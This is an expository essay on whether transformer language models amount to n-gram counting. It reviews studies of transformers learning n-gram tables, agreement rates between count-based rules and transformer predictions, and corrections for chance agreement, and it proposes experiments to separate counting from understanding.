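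Even a simple table can be hard to learn. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2025) studied one-layer transformers trained on a first-order chain. These models can represent the chain, because they only have to store the bigram probabilities. But training often got stuck at the unigram distribution, in a local minimum where every small change makes the loss worse. Deeper models reliably learned the bigrams. Whether such a minimum exists depends on the chain and details of the architecture.

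Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) compared transformers with smoothed counts in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* They generated random n-gram models, drew 50,000 training strings of about 40 symbols from each, and measured the KL divergence between the true and learned distributions over whole strings. In some of the n-gram models, the probabilities after each context were independent of those after any other. In others, the probabilities came from vectors for the individual symbols, so similar contexts had similar continuations. The table shows some of the results; lower numbers are better.

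| n | Symbols | Similar contexts behave alike? | Counts | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | no | 3.0 | 67.1 |
| 6 | 16 | no | 50.4 | 86.4 |
| 6 | 16 | yes | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 256 | yes | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 256 | yes | 67.6 | 16.9 |
| 12 | 256 | yes | 89.9 | 34.0 |

The first row is the most striking because the transformers did very badly despite having plenty of data for counting. With eight symbols there are 32,768 possible contexts of five symbols, and the training strings contain about two million symbols, or around 60 per context. Learning an arbitrary table entry by entry is evidently hard for transformers. They did far better than counts when contexts were long and similar contexts behaved alike, because they could apply what they learned from one context to new ones.

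Svete and colleagues say that counting worked equally well on both kinds of table, but with 16 symbols its divergence was 3.1 on the tables in which similar contexts behave alike and 50.4 on the others. The first kind was therefore easier in general, not just for models that can exploit the similarity. This makes the gap between counts and transformers within each row more informative than the difference between rows.

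In natural language, similar phrases often have similar continuations, as with "tired dog" and "weary dog", and this shared structure helps transformers. Natural language also contains arbitrary facts about particular phrases. These results suggest that a small transformer may follow the training counts less closely for those phrases, even where the counts are reliable.

### How much prompt statistics matter for natural text

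Prompt statistics are as useful as they can be in the experiments with random chains. Each sequence follows new probabilities, so counts over the whole training set don't help, and a few symbols recur constantly. Nguyen's held-out stories average about 220 tokens, from a vocabulary of about 32,700. Most contexts in these stories have few or no earlier matches, so a transformer still needs what it learned from the training text and has to weigh the prompt against it.

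*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes a task by Bietti and colleagues (2023) that is more realistic in this respect. All sequences follow the same bigram probabilities, except after certain trigger tokens, where the next token is fixed within a sequence but varies between sequences. To do well, a model must combine general bigram statistics with copying from the prompt, much as a story follows ordinary English but always continues "R" with "oxy".

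*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang et al., 2024) tested transformers on richer artificial languages, each defined by a small finite-state machine that the model had to infer from the prompt. Large transformers' predictions were closer on average to those of a 3-gram model (variational distance 0.21) than to the true probabilities (0.36), so the transformers shared many of the 3-gram model's errors. The 3-gram model was fixed, so a free choice of rules can't explain the similarity. The predictions of a standard algorithm for inferring hidden states, which in principle suits these languages better, were further from the transformers' predictions, at 0.31.

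Akyürek and colleagues also tested natural text, where adding attention heads designed to compute in-context n-grams lowered a transformer language model's perplexity by 6.7%. Prompt statistics therefore help predict real text, and the original transformer did not fully use them, since the extra heads would otherwise have made little difference. A rule based on exact prompt counts may therefore disagree with the transformer in some places because the rule predicts the text better.

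None of these studies adds prompt rules to a set like Nguyen's and measures agreement with a transformer trained on natural text, so they don't show how much agreement would rise, though it probably would for repeated names and phrases at least. A predictor could use both sources by finding the longest match within the prompt, counting what followed it, and interpolating between those counts and the training counts, with a weight that depends on the length and number of the matches. After one occurrence of "Roxy", this predictor would give "oxy" a high probability following "R".

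Nguyen's rules can't predict "Roxy" after "One day,", and exact matching would help less here, because an induction head can copy a name only if that name has already followed a similar context. If "One day," occurs for the first time, the nearest match in the prompt is a comma, which almost anything could have followed. The copying heads that Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer models are a better fit, because they attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, whatever preceded those tokens. A rule of this kind would need information from the training text to identify a name as plausible after "One day,".

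A fixed mixture of prompt and training counts would be a better test than adding prompt rules to Nguyen's set, because having more rules to choose from could raise agreement by chance. One could compare the mixture's agreement with the backoff rule's 56.7% on TinyStories. Repeating the measurement with counts from a different story would show how much of any gain comes from the prompt itself rather than from general patterns of English.

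## What high agreement shows about a model's competence

If simple counts match a language model's first choice 78% of the time, the model may seem to be little more than a counter itself. This deflationary argument has three premises:

1. For most predictions, a counting rule ranks the same token first as the model.
2. Counting rules involve no understanding.
3. Processes with matching outputs probably work in the same way.

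The conclusion is that the model produces most of its text by something like counting, however much its text suggests understanding.

Nobody seems to have used Nguyen's rates to defend this argument in print. Kambhampati (2024) defends a related view in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* He calls large language models "n-gram models on steroids" and says that what they do well is "a form of universal approximate retrieval". He means that they reconstruct a likely completion word by word from what they learned in training, rather than reasoning from principles. He still considers them useful for generating ideas, as long as a person or another program checks the results.

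His view differs from the deflationary argument because he describes approximate retrieval and doesn't claim that models reproduce exact counts. He also uses "n-gram" very broadly. In a footnote, he describes GPT-3.5 as roughly a 3,001-gram model because it predicts each token from the 3,000 before it. A counting model of that length would be useless, because almost no run of 3,000 tokens occurs twice. In his broad sense, every transformer with a limited context is an n-gram model by definition, however it computes its predictions, so the label can't show that a model lacks understanding.

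### Description and explanation

Nguyen draws a much weaker conclusion from his results. He distinguishes the form of a prediction, which is the function that turns the context and training counts into probabilities, from its selection, which determines which function applies in which context. He hoped to find that transformer predictions have simple forms even if their selection remains hidden, and his agreement rates concern only the form.

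Knowing a rule's form is enough to describe a prediction afterwards, but explaining the prediction also requires knowing how the rule is selected. Rules chosen afterwards have the same limitation as proverbs. Either "look before you leap" or "he who hesitates is lost" will usually describe a decision someone has already made, but neither helps people decide when to act.

The premise that a counting rule matches most predictions is ambiguous. Most predictions match some rule, but the rule can differ from one prediction to the next, so a single rule need not match most of them. The backoff rule, which Nguyen fixed in advance, matches 57% of predictions on TinyStories and 44% on Wikipedia.

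Choosing the rule can also be a large part of the prediction. After "the tired dog", the rule that uses the whole phrase predicted "slept" and the rule that ignores "tired" predicted "ran", so choosing between them determines the predicted word. Choosing one of 610 rules can convey up to 9.3 bits of information, while naming one of the 32,678 tokens in Nguyen's vocabulary takes 15. The choice conveys less in practice because many rules have no match or predict the same token, but the information it does convey comes from the transformer.

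In an example from *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a 3-gram model completing "London is the biggest city in" uses only "city in", and nothing in those words favors England over any other place. A rule that keeps "London" does better, but choosing it over the other rules requires recognizing that the answer depends on which city the sentence is about.

The selection might still be simple. If a procedure using only the context and the counts could pick rules almost as well as Nguyen did using the transformer's predictions, the selection would be little more than counting, and the deflationary argument would be much stronger.

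### Good predictors agree anyway

The premise that matching outputs indicate matching processes is the weakest of the three, because any two good predictors of the same text must often agree. Suppose two observers answer independently, one with accuracy m and the other with accuracy p. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, gives the rate at which both are right or both are wrong:

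m × p + (1 − m) × (1 − p).

If both are 95% accurate, the rate is 90.5%, even if they have nothing in common except being good at the task.

Two wrong next-token predictions are often different, so the second term overstates the agreement. But a transformer and a rule still agree whenever both are right, and Nguyen's figures put bounds on how much of the agreement this explains. On TinyStories, the transformer is right at 69.6% of positions and agrees with the best-fitting rule at 78.0%. Ignoring ties, both must be right at between 47.6% and 69.6% of positions, which accounts for 61% to 89% of the agreement. On Wikipedia, shared correct answers account for 31% to 84%.

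A correct answer is weak evidence of how a predictor reached it. "Time" follows "Once upon a" so regularly that a table of counts and a transformer would both predict it. Shared errors make up the remaining 11% to 39% of the agreement on TinyStories. They are more informative because there are usually many ways to be wrong, though some errors may match by chance.

Researchers who compare models have developed corrections for shared accuracy. Cohen's κ, which is commonly used to correct for chance agreement, isn't enough. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) gives an example in which two sets of answers to six questions are right on the same five and give different wrong answers to the sixth. Cohen's κ is 0.71, although the sets agree only on correct answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes CAPA, which takes the observed agreement, subtracts the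 agreement expected given the two models' accuracies, and divides the result by the largest value it could have. CAPA also takes the predicted probabilities into account. Nobody seems to have calculated it for a transformer and n-gram rules.

Matching outputs are weak evidence of a matching process. The longest-match rule of Liu and colleagues, which is fixed in advance, predicts 47% of the tokens in human text, but people don't produce those words by searching a corpus of 360 billion tokens. Much of what people write is predictable from what others have written, even when the writer understands every word.

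A deflationist can answer that we have independent evidence of how people write, while training pushes a transformer directly toward the counts. This makes it plausible that a transformer relies on counts in contexts that recur often. But most full contexts are new, and training rewards accurate predictions however the model arrives at them.

Applying a counting rule requires no understanding, since it only involves looking up a number in a table. But the counts summarize text written by people who mostly knew what they were writing about. A rule that completes "London is the capital of" with "England" is right because people who knew this wrote it down. A model that makes the same prediction may be repeating a common phrase, or it may have stored the fact in a form it can use elsewhere.

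Asking the model for the fact in another form can test this. Nguyen mentions the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", as an example of models relying too heavily on training statistics. Such a failure is much better evidence for the deflationary view than a matching prediction.

### The tokens that go unmatched

An agreement rate weights every position equally, but some tokens matter much more than others. After "rhin", the remaining tokens of "rhinoceros" add almost no information, while the next verb may determine what happens in the story.

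The unmatched tokens could carry most of the information in the text. Nguyen's model has a loss of 1.11 on held-out stories, which is 1.6 bits per token, or about 160 bits per 100 tokens. Nguyen doesn't report the loss separately for matched and unmatched positions, but suppose for illustration that the matched tokens average 0.8 bits. The 78 matched tokens would then carry 62 bits and the 22 unmatched ones 98, or 61% of the total. Unmatched tokens probably carry more information on average, because agreement is easiest where the transformer is confident.

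Other results suggest the same thing. Liu and colleagues' rule is poor at predicting the start of a name. Fehlauer and colleagues compared training runs and found that they differed more on content words than on function words.

Some mismatches in the story about Roxy the rhinoceros matter more than others. When Nguyen allowed only suffix rules, the best-fitting rule ranked "was" first in two places where the transformer ranked "saw" and "thought" first. After "found an", the rule ranked "old" first and the transformer ranked "unusual" first. In all three places, the transformer's word is more specific. But after "found an icy", the rule ranked "lake" first and the transformer ranked "pond" first, which makes hardly any difference to the story.

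Bits are also an imperfect measure of how much a word adds to a story's content. The name "Roxy" is hard to predict, but another name would do just as well. In "the ice was not safe", the word "not" may be fairly predictable, yet it reverses the meaning. The unmatched fifth of predictions may well carry most of a story's content, but to find out, someone would have to read the mismatches and judge how much each one matters.

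### From single tokens to whole texts

High agreement on single tokens doesn't imply high agreement on longer passages. If each token matches independently with probability a, all k tokens in a passage match with probability a^k.

| Agreement per token | 5 tokens in a row | 20 tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 56.7% (backoff rule, TinyStories) | 6% | 0.001% |
| 65.0% (full set, Wikipedia) | 12% | 0.02% |
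| 78.0% (full set, TinyStories) | 29% | 0.7% |
| 99% (hypothetical) | 95% | 82% |

Twenty tokens are only a sentence or two of a children's story. Real matches probably aren't independent, because stock phrases and the later pieces of long words are easy to predict for several tokens in a row. If a match raised the chance of a match at the next token from 78% to 85%, for example, still only 3.6% of twenty-token runs would match throughout, about five times as many as if matches were independent.

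Nguyen also measured agreement on existing stories, so the transformer and the rules received the real text at every position, whatever they had predicted before. When a model writes a story itself, each token it chooses becomes part of the context for the next. One different word can then change everything that follows, as when "she" replaces a new character's name, or almost nothing, as with "lake" and "pond". The low rates for long runs therefore show that one can't use agreement on single tokens to infer the quality of text written from counts, but they don't show that such text would be bad.

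The best-fitting rule can't write a story without the transformer, because choosing the rule at each step requires the transformer's distribution. Even if every token came from the chosen rule, the story would still depend on the transformer, so a coherent story would not show that counts are enough to write one.

Nguyen considers it intuitively clear that the best models go well beyond n-gram rules, but he did not test this. His example is writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request, which he thinks requires "a high-level conceptual understanding of language". He speculates that a similar method might still work for such models if the rules used categories of words instead of individual tokens, but he leaves open whether a reasonably simple set of such rules exists.

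### The best case for the counting view

A deflationist can retreat to the more modest claim that counts do a large part of the work, and several results support this.

As the rule set grows, its predictions get closer to the transformer's full next-token distribution, not just its top token. But a set with one constant rule for each vocabulary token might come nearly as close to that distribution.

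Agreement also stays nearly the same from 160 million to 1.4 billion weights, but because the rules are chosen freely, larger models could rely less on counting without agreement falling. One fixed formula for all words did fit larger models less well. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* adds that the largest Pythia models already outperformed smaller ones on standard benchmarks when their fit dropped, and suggests that their predictions reflected more complex cues by then.

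All these models are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and Nguyen describes his experiments as "far removed" from production systems. Developers also train the leading systems on tasks after those systems have learned to predict text. Stable agreement in models of up to 1.4 billion weights is therefore very weak evidence about what the leading systems do.

The fixed formula is nevertheless the best evidence for the modest claim, because it explains at least half of the variation in log-probability for most of training. But other processes could still account for much of the variation, even apart from the formula's use of similarity in meaning. A formula that explains exactly half of the variation still has a typical error 71% as large as the error from predicting the same log-probability for every word.

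Removing a bigram subnetwork ruins a model's predictions. Chang and Bergen also searched for small subnetworks that imitate the full model, and found that the smallest ones resembled the bigram rule more than they resembled the full model. Bigram prediction is apparently close to the best that a subnetwork with so few weights can do. But the full models resemble the bigram rule much less than the subnetworks do, so the other weights must change the predictions a lot.

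Errors that match the count-based predictions are more informative than any of this, because shared accuracy can't explain agreement on a wrong answer. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* cites studies in which models kept predicting common word sequences where they shouldn't, and in which larger models sometimes did so more. One such error would be finishing a proverb in the usual way after the user has asked for a different ending.

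### Evidence that would decide more

The most useful test cases are contexts in which counts and meaning lead to different predictions. Consider two invented openings:

- "Ben gave the kite to Mia. They both agree that the kite belongs to"
- "Ben got the kite from Mia. They both agree that the kite belongs to"

The last seven tokens are the same, so every one of Nguyen's rules makes the same prediction for both. The names also appear in the same order, so copying the first or the most recent name gives the same answer in both cases. If a model reliably ranks "Mia" first in one case and "Ben" first in the other, it must be using something else. Researchers would need many such pairs, with unusual verbs and situations, to rule out answers based on longer matches in the training text.

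*Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models* (2023) similarly distinguishes between two models' agreement on ordinary inputs and on altered ones. If a rule captures how a transformer makes a prediction, the two should still agree when the text changes. If they agree only on ordinary text, a better explanation is that both predict it accurately.

Kambhampati's group tested GPT-4 on Blocks World, a standard planning task about stacking blocks, and it solved about 30% of the problems. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, GPT-4's performance collapsed, while ordinary planning programs still solved the problems easily. This is good evidence that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar wording. It doesn't show that GPT-4 counted n-grams, because other methods that depend on familiar words would fail too. The tests covered models only up to GPT-4, so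 they don't show how current systems behave.

A procedure that chose rules without using the transformer and still came close to 78% agreement with it would support the strong form of the deflationary premise. The procedure could also generate stories on its own, which readers could compare with the transformer's.

The most direct test would be to change the counts by replacing "slept" with "ran" wherever it follows "the tired dog" in TinyStories, then training a new model on the edited text. If the model's prediction changed by about as much as the rule's, which is easy to calculate, the count for that phrase would be a cause of the prediction. If the new model still gave "slept" the higher probability, perhaps because tired children and tired cats sleep in other stories, it would be generalizing beyond the exact phrase. A 160-million-weight model would take little enough compute to train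 that the experiment could be repeated for many phrases.
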